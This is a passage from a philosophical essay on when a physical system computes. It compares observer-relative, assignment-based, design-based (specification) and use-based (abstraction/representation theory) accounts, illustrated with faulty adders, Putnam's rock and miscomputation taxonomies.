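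White argues that intensionality is common in the sciences. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature, pressure and volume rather than by the position of every molecule, partly because people live at the larger scale. Entropy depends on such a choice of large-scale quantities, yet an ice cube melts whichever quantities anyone chooses. White quotes the physicists Cosma Shalizi and Christopher Moore, who point out that if entropy were just a measure of someone's uncertainty, an ice cube would melt when that person became ignorant enough about it.

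So if people need an assignment to *describe* something, it does not follow that the thing *exists* only by assignment. That is enough to block the move from step 2 to step 3, but it does not show that computing is like melting. An ice cube cannot melt incorrectly, so nobody has to say which description it is supposed to fit. Whether a gate in a calculator has given the wrong output depends on which of its readings is the right one, and nothing in White's examples would determine which one that is.

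Thompson gives a more direct counterexample, the genetic code. Three-letter stretches of DNA specify amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. In nearly every organism, AAG specifies lysine and GGC specifies glycine. The biologist John Maynard Smith remarked that it is hard to see why a code with these two swapped would be any better or worse. The code therefore looks like an arbitrary assignment of symbols, but no outside observer made it, and the cell's own machinery reads it. White also uses DNA, and adds that once some scheme had arisen by accident, it had good reasons to persist, because shared genetic machinery makes viable variants easier to produce.

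Searle could reply that the cell contains only chemistry and that "code" is our word for it. Thompson partly concedes this when he says that talk of coding abbreviates a long and very stable chain of chemical events. But "pumping" also abbreviates a long chain of events in heart muscle, and Searle counts pumping as a fact about the heart. He would have to explain why coding is not likewise a fact about the cell.

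In *Models, maps and metaphors*, Erden defends Searle by appealing to Kant's view that people can know things only as they appear, not as they are in themselves. Endicott had proposed that a system really computes when its causal structure matches the formal structure of the computation. He had also pointed out that the natural sciences include types that different materials can realise and that do not depend on observers. Erden replies that people must first recognise something as a system, and that they can't step outside their own understanding to check whether it "simply is" one. Erden gives the example of a flock of migrating birds, which forms a "v" only by comparison with a letter that people use.

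This defence removes the contrast Searle needs between computing and processes such as pumping and photosynthesis. If a pattern is observer-relative just because observers have to recognise it, then those processes are observer-relative too. The flock is also a poor example for Erden's purposes. Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, points out that waterfowl flew in this formation long before there were people to see it. The two lines of birds form an angle whether or not anyone compares it to a letter.

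### Chairs, money and abandoned calculators

Preston thinks Searle was right about something but gave it the wrong name. He argues that a calculator computes because its designers once assigned the digits 0 and 1 to two kinds of electrical state, not because anyone is observing it or because of what anyone now thinks about it. He calls this assignment-dependence. Many chairs probably never get used, but they are still chairs because people designed them to be. Whether a tree trunk is a table, however, may well depend on whether someone is using it as one.

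It matters whether computation depends on present observers or on past assignments. *Cognitivism and Explanatory Relativity* (1998) reports that Searle counts a property as intrinsic if the world would still contain it after all observers and users ceased to exist. If everyone vanished while a solar-powered calculator was halfway through a division, the computing would seem to stop at that moment by Searle's test, even though nothing in the calculator had changed. On Preston's view, the calculator would finish the division. Another problem with the test, the same paper points out, is that beliefs would vanish along with the believers, yet Searle counts people's beliefs as intrinsic to them.

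Preston's version also makes it clearer that facts about computing need not be subjective. "Subjective" can mean that something is a matter of opinion or that it would not exist without minds, and money is subjective only in the second sense. A banknote is currency because a central bank gave it that status, and someone who tries to pay with a note from a board game has made a mistake. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) treats facts about money as objective facts that exist only because people agree on them. According to Preston, Searle later denied that "observer-dependent" means "arbitrary", because not just any piece of circuitry will work as an AND gate. The agents do not have to be human either, and Searle has described beaver dams and birds' nests as cases of animals imposing functions on objects.

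Endicott argues that some ways of treating a thing are correct and others are not. Preston agrees, but replies that either way of labelling a circuit's two voltages would work equally well, so somebody has to make an arbitrary choice. Preston imagines a piece of paper that two countries have separately adopted as currency, worth one dollar in the first and five pounds in the second. The paper alone does not determine its value, but there is a correct answer in each country.

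But Preston's own argument has a gap. He says that without an assignment people would have no conception of what an electronic device was doing and no way of recognising it as computation. He then concludes that devices compute *in virtue of* an assignment. This is again a step from what people need in order to understand something as computation to what makes it computation. The gap does little harm in the case of calculators, because their designers did make the assignment, but nobody made one for a nerve cell.

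Preston says that scientists may have good reasons to describe natural systems as computing, but that they would be extending the concept and should not pretend to have made a discovery. Yet extending a concept can involve a discovery, as it did when astronomers first classed the sun as a star. Whether "computer" is more like "star" or "banknote" depends on how much of what makes something a calculator comes from its designers.

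## Design: computers as artefacts built to a specification

In the strict version of the teleological account, a machine's designers are the most obvious source of its purpose. Philosophers of technology have a general theory of what designers contribute to the things they make, and Raymond Turner, a philosopher of computer science, has extended it to programs and computing machines.

### Structure and function

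A technical artefact is an object people make for a practical purpose. Peter Kroes and others hold that such objects have a dual nature, because a full account must describe both their physical structure and their intended function. Turner (2013), in *Programming Languages as Technical Artifacts*, gives the example of a kettle. Its structure might be a copper vessel that holds two pints, while its function is to take in water and give out boiling water, which is also the function of a steel kettle.

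Turner contrasts artefacts with money, whose function has no necessary connection with its physical structure. A central bank can declare a slip of paper to be currency, but it can't make a sieve work as a kettle that way. Computers are like kettles in that a designer has to find a structure that will do the job. But Turner also thinks that the right structure is not enough, and that an object that does arithmetic by accident is not a calculator.

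Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas describe what a designer contributes as a use plan, a way of using an object to reach some goal. Designers work out the plan and pass it on to users. For a kettle, the plan is to fill it, switch it on, wait and pour. For a pocket calculator, it includes pressing keys to enter the numbers and reading the answer off the display. Wiggershaus derives an artefact's function from its use plan.

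The plan also separates functions from side effects. *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a phone that warms up during a long call. The warmth is a side effect because nobody's plan for making a call depends on it.

### How a description becomes a specification

A specification describes the function of a program or computing machine by stating what output each input should produce. The description can be pure mathematics. In Turner's view, it becomes a specification when someone gives it authority over a physical thing, so that the thing is correct or incorrect depending on whether it matches the description.

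He illustrates this with an imagined example. An abstract memory has two locations, l and r, each of which holds 0 or 1. Each of its four instructions puts a 0 or a 1 into one location. Someone walking through a field finds stones that change colour at four temperatures, T1 to T4, as follows.

| Stone (contents of l, r) | T1: put 1 in r | T2: put 0 in r | T3: put 1 in l | T4: put 0 in l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
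| red (0, 0) | blue (0, 1) | red (0, 0) | green (1, 0) | red (0, 0) |
| blue (0, 1) | blue (0, 1) | red (0, 0) | yellow (1, 1) | blue (0, 1) |
| green (1, 0) | yellow (1, 1) | green (1, 0) | green (1, 0) | red (0, 0) |
| yellow (1, 1) | yellow (1, 1) | green (1, 0) | yellow (1, 1) | blue (0, 1) |

The stones match the memory for every starting state and every instruction, so the finder might theorise that they behave like a memory. If a green stone then stayed green at T1 instead of turning yellow, the theory would be wrong and the finder should revise it. If the finder had instead decided to use the stones as a computer's memory, the same event would mean that the stone was faulty, and the finder would keep the table and replace the stone. The mathematics and the stones are the same in both cases, and the only difference is which of them the finder would correct after a mismatch.

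Working from physics, Horsman and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction in *When does a physical system compute?*. When the theory and the device don't match, a scientist changes the theory, while an engineer changes the device. They add that neither is computing yet, because computing begins only when people are confident enough of the match to rely on the device for answers they do not already have.

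A specification sets a standard that a device may fail to meet. Turner's *Computational Intention* discusses a program that uses Euclid's method to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A mathematician can prove that the method works, but only experiments can show that a particular device running the program gives the right answers.

Real specifications are also messier than the stones example suggests. Turner accepts that engineers sometimes revise the specification instead of the machine, for instance when meeting it would cost too much. Petricek (2015), in *Miscomputation in Software Development. Learning to Live with Errors*, notes that large software systems rarely have a full specification, although they have plenty of errors. The standard for what counts as an error must then come partly from unwritten expectations. A defender of the strict version can accept this, because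 those expectations still belong to agents, but the standard is then less definite than the word "specification" implies.

### Why the machine cannot set its own standard

Turner objects that defining a machine's function as whatever it actually does, without a specification, leaves no room for malfunction. He sees the same problem in Cummins's theory of function. If a machine's behaviour determined what "13 × 74" meant on that machine, then a power cut that made it print 16 instead of 962 would make 16 the right answer.

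Turner cites the philosopher Saul Kripke in support. Kripke observed that machines can malfunction because wires melt or gears slip, but that a programmer might have been counting on a wire to melt, in which case the machine would be working perfectly when it did. So whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on both what happened inside it and what its designer wanted.

Kripke also raised a problem for anyone who relies on designers' intentions. His function "quus" gives the same results as addition for all the numbers a designer has dealt with, but different results for some larger ones. Kripke argued that nothing in the designer's past behaviour or state of mind determines whether she meant plus or quus. If so, her intentions don't determine which function her machine is supposed to compute.

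Turner replies that the agreed rules of addition, not anyone's mental states, give "plus" its meaning. The designer's intention only gives those rules authority over the machine. This is a reasonable answer for calculators, though it makes their function depend on a community's shared practice as well as on the designer. The strict version can allow that, since communities consist of agents. A sceptic could still ask what makes the community's practice one of adding rather than quadding, but every theory of meaning faces that problem.

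### An adder that returns 5 for 2 + 2

Suppose an adder takes two numbers from 0 to 3 and shows their sum in binary on three lamps, where a lit lamp means 1. A short circuit then leaves the right-hand lamp permanently lit.

| Input | Specified output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 010 (2) | 011 (3) |
| 1 + 2 | 011 (3) | 011 (3) |
| 2 + 2 | 100 (4) | 101 (5) |
| 3 + 3 | 110 (6) | 111 (7) |

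Like the phone that displayed 54 for 7 × 8, the adder still obeys physics and carries out a perfectly good mathematical function,

g(x, y) = 2⌊(x + y)/2⌋ + 1,

where the half-brackets mean "round down to a whole number". In words, it adds the two inputs and then adds 1 more if the result is even. For the inputs 2 and 2, half of 4 is 2, and twice 2 plus 1 is 5. An engineer who wanted a machine for computing g would have no complaint. The 5 is wrong only because the specification called for x + y.

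In *The Importance of Miscomputation* (The Brains Blog, 2015), Piccinini argues that the simple mapping account can do little to explain errors of this kind, because some mapping will fit a physical system whatever happens to it. The stricter conditions that Chalmers added do not help either. The faulty adder is as reliable as a sound one, it would have given g(x, y) for any other inputs, and its separate parts do separate jobs.

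The specification also has to cover how to read the lamps. A short circuit can make Szangolies's box of switches and lamps give 5 for 2 + 2, but a working box gives the same answer if the user swaps the 1s and 0s.

### Where the error lies

Alan Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a machine fails to carry out its instructions, from errors of conclusion, in which it carries them out but they do not achieve what people wanted. In 2013 Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero expanded this distinction into a classification of errors, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. The classification assumes that a computing system has several levels. The top level is somebody's intention to solve a problem, followed by the specification, the algorithm (the procedure for solving the problem), the program in a language such as Python, the machine code and the physical execution.

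| Kind of error | What goes wrong | How 2 + 2 might come out as 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The requirements are inconsistent | The customer wants correct sums but also wants every output to be odd |
| Failure | One level does not meet the requirements set above it | The algorithm adds an extra 1 at the end |
| Slip | The programmer breaks a rule of the programming language | The program never sets its running total to 0, and the total happens to start at 1 |
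| Operational malfunction | The hardware does not work properly | A short circuit keeps the right-hand lamp lit |

The best-known real case is the bug in Intel's Pentium processor. Its floating-point unit, which does arithmetic with fractions, got some divisions wrong, and Intel eventually had to recall the processor. Horsman and colleagues explain that the fault began as a software bug and then became a permanent part of the hardware design. The chips therefore matched their circuit layout, but Intel's customers judged them by whether they divided correctly.

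Turner describes implementation as a relation between a specification and an artefact, applied to one pair of levels at a time. The algorithm is the artefact that has to meet the specification, and it then serves as a specification for the program, and so on down to the hardware. Primiero objected in 2020 that this relation joins only neighbouring levels. He argued that it treats every miscomputation as a mismatch between one level and the next, so it gives a poor account of errors that start high up and pass down through several levels.

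Turner could reply that one can trace such errors link by link along the chain. But two errors can cancel out. Suppose the program wrongly adds an extra 1, and the right-hand lamp is broken and never lights. According to the program, the lamps should show 101 for 2 + 2, but they show 100, which is the correct answer. To see that the output is what the customer wanted despite the two faulty links, one has to compare the bottom level directly with the top one.

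Primiero's replacement allows that comparison because it defines implementation as a relation of instantiation between a level and any level above it. A physical process can therefore instantiate the machine code, the algorithm and the specification at once. As Wiggershaus explains, each level pairs something in the system with the concepts people use to understand it. A system is correct only if it is correct at every level, so the lucky adder does not count as correct. One can also ask separately whether a system has the functions required by the specification, whether it has those intended in the algorithm, and whether it executes its program properly.

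The teleological account can use either relation, since both begin with what somebody wanted. It is harder to decide whose wants count. Primiero notes in *Design, Malfunction, Validity* that malware can change a system's design, and that an infected computer may comply perfectly with the changed design. By that standard the computer is not malfunctioning, though its owner would say it is. A proponent of the strict version can say that the computer works correctly relative to the attacker's plan and incorrectly relative to the owner's, but then there may be no further fact about whether it works correctly.

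### Whether errors show that computing needs a purpose

Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues that none of these errors is computational. If the design or the program is bad, the fault lies with the people responsible, and the machine correctly carries out the instructions it has. If the hardware breaks down completely, the machine stops computing, and if it breaks down partly, the machine computes something else. Dewhurst's example is an AND gate whose sensitivity to voltage changes until it behaves as an OR gate. On this view, a component follows a rule just by responding as its physical structure dictates, so the gate now correctly follows the rule for OR. By the same reasoning, the short-circuited adder computes g correctly.

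Dewhurst accepts that the gate is a malfunctioning component, and that people may speak loosely of miscomputation when a machine doesn't do what it is supposed to. But he thinks only what the machine actually does is relevant to what it computes.

The adder's output is wrong only if the adder has a purpose. To get from this to the teleological account's claim that computing itself requires a purpose, one must also assume that anything that computes could compute incorrectly. Dewhurst rejects that assumption.

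A defender of the teleological account can ask Dewhurst why the altered gate computes at all, since a falling stone's behaviour also depends on its physical structure. Dewhurst would answer that only certain mechanisms contain digits and processors. But these are components with particular functions, and on his view those functions depend on an explanatory perspective. So he too needs something besides physical structure to explain why the stone doesn't compute, though it need not be a purpose. Errors are therefore a good reason to think that purposes determine whether a result is right, but a weaker reason to think that nothing computes without a purpose.

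### Designed machines that don't compute

Suppose an inventor builds a mechanical adder whose gears jam at the first turn of the handle, so it never adds anything. Like the calculator that left the factory without its chip, it has the function of computing but doesn't compute. Being designed to compute is therefore not sufficient for computing, but this is no objection to an account that treats purpose only as a necessary condition.

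The line between computing badly and not computing is harder to draw. The short-circuited adder gives the right answer for 8 of its 16 pairs of inputs, and most people would say that it computes with errors. Piccinini, whom Dewhurst quotes, defines miscomputation as failing to "follow every step of the procedure" that a system is supposed to follow to reach the correct output. Taken literally, this includes the jammed machine, which follows no steps. A defender should add that the machine must complete a good part of the procedure. This leaves the boundary vague, but other activities, such as singing, also lack a sharp boundary between doing them badly and not doing them.

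### Computers that nobody designed

Horsman and colleagues discuss a liquid-crystal display that experimenters turned into a computing device by evolutionary search. In such a search, a program tries many settings of the device, scores each by how well the device performs some task, and varies the best ones to produce new settings. The resulting device worked, but the experimenters had no physical model of how it worked. Horsman and colleagues conclude that a computer does not need to be intelligently designed.

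The defender's best reply is that the experimenters did supply a specification. They chose the task and the scoring method, and the search discarded settings that did badly but kept the task. Kroes's functional descriptions cover only inputs and outputs, so a maker can meet one without knowing what happens in between. Brewers, for example, made beer for thousands of years before anyone understood yeast. Because the experimenters didn't know how their device worked, nobody could confidently build a larger version or trust the device outside the range of their tests. This limits the device's reliability but doesn't deprive it of a purpose. The reply does not apply to natural selection, because nobody chose what it would favour.

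The display raises a second difficulty, since its manufacturer presumably meant it to show pictures. Turner's log example offers an answer. Someone finds a log in a field and decides to use it as a doorstop. Nobody constructed the log, but the idea of a doorstop is now the standard for judging it, so it fails if it rolls away. Similarly, the coloured stones become a memory when their finder decides to use them as one. Turner treats such a decision as the limiting case of making something.

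On this reply, the user of a repurposed object is a kind of designer. That is plausible, but "design" then means little more than holding an object to a standard, and design in the ordinary sense is not necessary for computing. The strict version is compatible with this, because it also allows use to supply the purpose. The reply doesn't make computing too easy either, since a brick will not add even if someone decides to treat it as an adder.

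The accidental duplicate is a more serious problem. Suppose lightning strikes a scrapyard and the debris happens to form an exact copy of a laptop, including everything in its memory. Nobody knows the copy exists, and the original is in an empty office. At midnight both machines begin adding up the same column of stored figures, and the same pattern of current runs through both. According to the strict version, the original is computing, because people designed it to and set it the task, but the duplicate is not.

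A defender can point out that many things are what they are because of their history. A dent that the wind makes in sand is not a footprint, even if it exactly matches one. The laptops' histories also affect what counts as an error. If a fault later made both machines store the wrong total, only the original would have failed at something it was supposed to do, because nobody designed the duplicate to do anything. Appealing to natural selection would not give the duplicate a function either, since it has no ancestors.

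This is a good reason to say that the duplicate cannot *mis*compute, but a less convincing reason to say that it does not compute. A technician would explain how the original reached its total by describing the program, the stored figures and the steps between them, and the same explanation would work for the duplicate. If the word "compute" belongs in the explanation of the original, it is hard to see why it should be left out for the duplicate. The defender can call the duplicate a *potential* computer, Horsman and colleagues' term for a system that could compute but that nothing is using to do so. On that view, the duplicate starts to compute when somebody finds it, types in 7 × 8 and reads 56 off the screen, even though its circuits work as they did before.

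## Interpretation and use: encoding an input and decoding an output

*When does a physical system compute?*, by Clare Horsman, Susan Stepney, Rob Wagner and Viv Kendon, argues that a potential computer becomes an actual one when someone uses it, for example by typing in 7 × 8 and reading off 56. The four researchers wanted a way to decide whether unusual devices, such as quantum machines and slime moulds, are really computing. Their abstraction/representation theory, or AR theory, is the most detailed account of what it means to use something as a computer. It starts from the use of mathematics in physics.

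### Two routes to the same number

Physicists describe physical things with mathematical models, and AR theory calls the step from a thing to its model "representation". One thing can have many models. Horsman, Kendon and Stepney (2018), in *Abstraction/Representation Theory and the Natural Science of Computation*, give the example of a glass bead. A physicist might represent the bead by its volume when studying its mechanics, and by its refractive index and shape when studying how it bends light.

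Suppose a bath contains 20 litres of water, and a tap then runs into it for two minutes. AR theory describes this with a diagram that has the following parts.

- p is the bath at the start, and m(p) is its model, here just the number 20.
- H is the physical change that the running tap brings about. It turns p into p′, the fuller bath.
- C is the corresponding change in the model. If the theory is that the tap delivers 10 litres a minute, C is "add 20".
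- m(p′) is the model of the fuller bath, which someone obtains by measuring the water.

Two routes lead from the bath at the start to a number for the final volume. One is to model the bath and then calculate, which gives C(m(p)) = 20 + 20 = 40. The other is to run the tap and then measure, which gives m(p′), say 39.6. The theory is good enough if

|C(m(p)) − m(p′)| < ε,

where ε is the largest error that anyone is prepared to accept. The error here is 0.4 litres, which is fine for having a bath but might not be for mixing chemicals. This is the test from the two-state automaton again, with C in place of f and some room for error. In practice, as Horsman and colleagues note, a student measuring a well-understood device for an assignment can accept a larger ε than a team looking for the Higgs boson.

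People can use the same diagram for different purposes.

| Activity | What they start with | What they do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | A bath and an untested theory | Follow both routes and compare the results | Whether the theory is any good |
| Prediction | A bath and a trusted theory | Calculate, and leave the tap off | How full the bath would be |
| Computing | A sum and a trusted theory | Fill the bath to 20 litres, run the tap for two minutes and read the level | The answer to 20 + 20 |

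Horsman and colleagues define computing as using a physical system to predict the result of a calculation. This is the reverse of using mathematics to make predictions about a physical system.

Computing also requires going from the model to the physical system, a step that experiments do not require. Measuring a bath gives a number, but starting from a number requires knowing how to produce a bath that it describes. This step can be difficult, and an experimenter may struggle to prepare a quantum state that a theorist can write down in one line. Much of the work of designing computers goes into making it easy. Users of Charles Babbage's mechanical calculating engines entered a number by turning a dial to the right mark. Punch-card machines were harder to use because users had to know exactly which holes to make, and they often got them wrong.

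### Adding 01 and 10

The main example in the paper is a digital computer that adds the binary numbers 01 and 10 (1 and 2 in decimal).

1. **Encode.** The user puts the numbers into the machine. If a high voltage stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0, then 01 becomes low-high in one part of the hardware and 10 becomes high-low in another.
2. **Evolve.** The circuits change the voltages, and the output ends up as high-high. Nobody works out the sum on paper.
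3. **Decode.** The user reads high-high as 11, which is 3 in decimal.

People often have to turn a practical problem into a mathematical one before they can encode it. For example, six friends splitting a £50 restaurant bill have to think of the problem as 50 ÷ 6 before they can press the right keys on a calculator.

Decoding need not be the reverse of encoding. In one kind of computing with nuclear magnetic resonance, the inputs are the phases and time delays of radio pulses, but the output is the strength of a signal. Some devices fit more than one interpretation, such as the gate that can be read as computing either AND or OR. According to AR theory, what such a device computes depends on which encoding and decoding somebody actually uses.

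Horsman and colleagues list four conditions that a physical system must meet to be usable as a computer.

1. People have a theory of the device that they have tested in relevant situations and are confident in.
2. They have a way of representing the device's states that works in both directions, for encoding inputs and for decoding outputs.
3. The device has at least one basic physical operation that turns input states into output states.
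4. The theory, the representation and the operations together make the two routes through the diagram agree.

The theory has to cover untested cases. An adder for 64-digit binary numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible pairs of inputs, too many to try, so engineers test each kind of gate and develop a theory of what happens when they connect gates together. Because the theory must make predictions, AR theory does not allow anyone to observe a system's behaviour and then choose a computation to fit it.

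Decoding depends on a theory too. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. The physicists had misread the arrival times because a cable was not connected as they thought. Someone using a computer with a miswired display could misread its output in the same way.

The requirement of confidence is harder to defend. D-Wave originally presented its machines as performing quantum annealing, a way of solving optimisation problems with quantum effects. Researchers later decided that this theory did not predict the machines' abilities well, and began testing them as black boxes. A lack of understanding is a good reason not to rely on a machine, but it does not show that the machine isn't computing. Suppose someone finds a box that happens to add perfectly, enters 2 and 2, and reads 4. According to AR theory, she has done an experiment. After a few hundred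 successful trials, the same key presses would count as computing. That makes sense as an account of when *she* is using the box to compute, but the box itself is the same before and after the trials.

### The student and the cat

A bath that fills from a dripping tap overnight may go through the same changes as one that somebody is using to add numbers. The difference is that nobody uses the first bath to encode or decode anything. AR theory therefore requires a representational entity that does the encoding and decoding, usually a programmer, designer or user.

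Horsman and colleagues argue that whether a system is computing is still a matter of fact, not opinion. They give the example of a student solving a problem on a calculator. The student exists, and anyone watching closely can find out whether she is entering information and reading it off. If two observers disagree about this, one of them is wrong. Horsman and colleagues compare the case to the waggle dance of bees, another factual question, which scientists came to accept as communication in the 1960s after a long debate.

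They also deny that a representational entity has to be human or conscious. Engineers who study communication routinely treat circuits and light detectors as senders and receivers, and an artificial intelligence could use a calculator just as the student does. Nor does a human who takes part in a computation always count as its representational entity. The first "computers" were groups of people who each did small, repetitive parts of a large calculation. If they knew nothing about the overall problem, they were components of the computer, and the people who set the problem were its representational entities. (A clerk who adds two numbers along the way still encodes and decodes that sum, so she can be a component in the large calculation and a representational entity in the small one.)

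Suppose a cat walks across a keyboard and happens to type a program for solving a differential equation. Horsman and colleagues say that "the cat is calculating" would be a poor hypothesis, because the encoding would require knowledge of differential equations that cats do not have.

This verdict on the cat is right, but it fits badly with their claim that a representational entity does not have to *intend* to compute. The cat does not understand what it typed, and it is hard to describe that understanding without mentioning what the typist meant to do. Stepney and Kendon (2020), in *The representational entity in physical computing*, run into a similar difficulty when they add the entity to the diagram. Their example is a person with two apples in one hand and three in the other who wants to know how many there are altogether. The person's brain starts in a state of having a question, and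 using a calculator brings it to a state of having the answer. Stepney and Kendon say that the entity "owns" the problem and "desires" the solution, putting both words in quotation marks. People literally want answers, but a light detector does not, and it is unclear what "desires" adds in its case.

Horsman, Kendon and Stepney try to avoid the difficulty by treating representation as a mapping from physical to abstract things, with no built-in intention or meaning. But mappings are easy to find, as Putnam showed with his example of a rock, so something else must determine which one an entity is *using*. The student's intentions would determine this in her case. AR theory needs another answer for circuits, and without one it is only loosely a teleological account.

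### When nobody reads the answer

Suppose the student enters 7 × 8 and leaves without looking at the display. The calculator shows 56 for a minute and then switches off. According to Horsman and colleagues, the calculator has not computed anything, because nobody decoded the output. Fletcher (2018), in *Computers in Abstraction/Representation Theory*, also takes the theory to require that someone actually encode the input and decode the output, not just that someone could have.

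Horsman and colleagues defend this with an analogy to Egyptian hieroglyphs. After people forgot how to read them, and before scholars deciphered the Rosetta Stone, an inscription was only potentially a communication. It became an actual one when someone could read it again.

The analogy supports a weaker condition than the one they need, namely that somebody must be able to decode the output. Nobody was able to read hieroglyphs during those centuries, but plenty of people can read a calculator. The calculator in the empty room is therefore more like an inscription in a sealed tomb at a time when every scribe could have read it, and the weaker condition would count it as computing. Searle seems to have had something like this condition in mind in 2014, when he wrote that state changes in a machine are computations only "relative to some actual or possible consciousness" that can interpret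 them.

Communicating also takes two parties, but computing may not. If a letter never arrives, the sender has written it but failed to communicate. Most people would likewise say that the calculator worked out 56 even if nobody read the result.

Under the stronger condition, if a machine runs a calculation overnight, whether it is computing at three in the morning depends on whether someone reads the result at nine. This is odd, but it doesn't require the reading to affect what happened earlier. Whether a goal in the tenth minute is the winning goal also depends on the rest of the match. But being the winning goal doesn't explain how the ball got into the net, whereas people do explain how a machine arrived at 56 by saying that it computed 7 × 8. That explanation does not seem to depend on what happens afterwards.

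Many computers have no human reader. The chip that controls a car's anti-lock brakes, for example, sends its output straight to the brakes. When a controller is physically coupled to the system it controls, Stepney and Kendon treat the controlled system as a proxy for the representational entity, which lets them say that the controller computes. But if the brakes do the decoding, the decoder understands even less than the cat did. If the decoder is instead the engineer who designed the car, then a system can compute because of how it was designed, even if nobody reads its output, and the calculator in the empty room should also count as computing.

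In *Information Processing Artifacts*, the engineer Anderson (2019) defends the requirement of use more directly. He distinguishes a machine's computational *capacity*, which depends on its physical structure, from its computational *function*, which comes from agents who use it to reach their goals. In his view, a laptop that nobody is using may go through all the right states and so display its capacity, but it is not computing. "Artifacts don't compute, agents compute," he writes. He compares the unused laptop to the binoculars on the observation deck of the Empire State Building, which still focus light from the Statue of Liberty when the deck is closed, though nobody would say that they are viewing the statue. Similarly, he thinks it is more accurate to say that IBM's engineers used the computer Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov at chess than that Deep Blue beat him.

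The comparison works partly because English has separate words for what the binoculars do (focusing) and what the visitor does (viewing). The only everyday word for what a calculator does apart from its user is "computing". Anderson calls this activity a "display of computational capacity". With that phrase available, much of the disagreement about the unused laptop becomes a disagreement about which activity should be called "computing", since everyone agrees on what the circuits are doing.

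Anderson's theory may support even more strongly than AR theory the claim that the calculator in the empty room computes. On his account, someone uses a device to compute by loading an input, letting the device change state and reading the output. "Reading" means copying the output to something the user has access to, such as a display or a file. The student started the calculation and the display showed 56, so she seems to have used the calculator to compute 7 × 8 without finding out the answer.

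### Stopping the decoder from doing all the work

If encoding and decoding determine whether a system computes, there has to be some limit on what they can involve. Fletcher shows that without one, a rock would compute almost anything if it counted as its own representational entity. As in Putnam's argument, some encoding will pair the rock's states with the right answers to almost any question. Disqualifying rocks as representational entities is not enough, because the same problem would arise if a person chose the encoding.

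Horsman, Kendon and Stepney reply that whoever drew up the table pairing the rock's states with answers has already done all the computing. Fletcher agrees that this is intuitively right, but points out that AR theory doesn't specify how much work the encoding may do. Defenders of the theory also can't simply count all the preparatory work as part of the computation. Engineers use computers to design computers, so they would have to count the work done by those earlier machines and the work that went into designing those machines too.

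Anderson notes that a device might only preserve its input, while the measuring equipment that reads it does all the computing. The user, who sees only the result, could not tell. To find out more precisely where the computing happens, Anderson proposes two measures that apply to the device alone.

- *Fidelity* measures how well one can tell apart final states that should give different outputs.
- *Faithfulness* measures how similar the final states are when they should give the same output.

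A device that is supposed to compute AND but just stores its two inputs has perfect fidelity, because its state for (1, 1) is easy to tell apart from the other three. But its faithfulness is poor, because it keeps (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) separate when they should all end up as the same state. For the same reason, Chalmers's device that recorded every input would score badly on faithfulness as a tester of prime numbers.

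The measures are less useful for functions that never give the same output for two different inputs. The function NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. A wire that leaves its voltage unchanged computes NOT if the user reads the output with the labels 0 and 1 swapped, and neither measure would show a fault. So Anderson's measures can identify a device that does only part of the computation, but they do not remove the user's freedom to choose labels.

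To solve this problem, Fletcher restricts who can encode and decode. In his revised version, agential AR theory, the representational entity must be an agent that can understand the abstract problem and the encoding, observe how the physical process turns out, and gather evidence about whether the theory of the device is correct. People qualify, rocks do not, and he leaves the question of animals and artificial intelligences to cognitive science. An encoding counts only if agents can understand it, which excludes a vast table of rock states. He accepts the drawback that bacteria may no longer qualify as their own representational entities.

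Most people who use a phone don't know how it represents numbers. Fletcher replies that its designers do, and that users belong to the same community and could learn it from them. An alien computer would be different, because people would have to develop and test a theory of it before they could compute with it. Anderson requires only that users know how to use a device, not why it works, which better describes everyday computer users.

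Fletcher's requirement of intelligibility excludes complicated encodings but not simple ones. The labelling that made Putnam's rock run through A, B, A, B has only four rows, and anyone can understand it. The original theory's requirement of prediction does exclude it, because nobody could have used the labelling to find out anything they did not already know.

### How much depends on the agents

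According to Fletcher, how large ε may be depends on the agent's purposes and interests. A bath that gives 39.6 for 20 + 20 may therefore be computing for one person but not for another.

Wiggershaus uses ε to define one kind of miscomputation. The machine has computed correctly if its output is within the margin and miscomputed if it isn't, so the same physical process can be correct for one purpose and incorrect for another. Fletcher is less consistent about errors. He credits AR theory with explaining miscomputation, for example when a chip overheats and its designers' theory no longer applies to it. But he later writes that unsuccessful computations are not computations, which would mean that the overheated chip had stopped computing rather than miscomputed.

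Anderson can allow for errors because a machine's function, on his theory, does not depend on how well it performs. He defines its reliability as

Σ qᵢrᵢ,

where qᵢ is how often the user enters input i and rᵢ is the probability that the machine then gives the right output. If a user enters every pair of inputs into the short-circuited adder equally often, its reliability is 0.5, because half its answers are right. If she happens to enter only pairs with odd sums, it is 1, although the adder is just as broken. Reliability in this sense describes the machine and the user's habits together.

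A single success also shows very little about a computer. Anderson contrasts a computer with a stapler, which we know can fasten paper once it has fastened one stack. Feeding a few pennies into a coin sorter does not show that it can sort coins, because we also need to see what it does with other kinds. Similarly, the claim that a device computes AND covers all four pairs of inputs.

Wiggershaus gives agents the largest role. On his theory, they contribute to any computation by deciding which physical features count and how these are related, supplying the mapping between those features and an abstract computation, and saying what the machine is supposed to do. The first contribution is his answer to Newman's objection that a collection of things has no single structure of its own. For example, people give a logic gate a definite structure by choosing to attend to the voltages on certain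 wires and ignore everything else about it.

He draws on the philosophy of scientific models, where many hold that a thing represents something only once someone uses it to do so. One of his examples is the Phillips machine, which pumps water through pipes. Economists can use it as a model of a national economy, but other people could use the same flow of water to solve certain differential equations. Whether it serves as a model or a computer depends on what its users are trying to find out.

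Wiggershaus's account limits what people can make a given thing compute. It requires that a different starting state would have led to a correspondingly different output. To run a new program, someone has to change the machine physically; thinking of it as running a different program is not enough.

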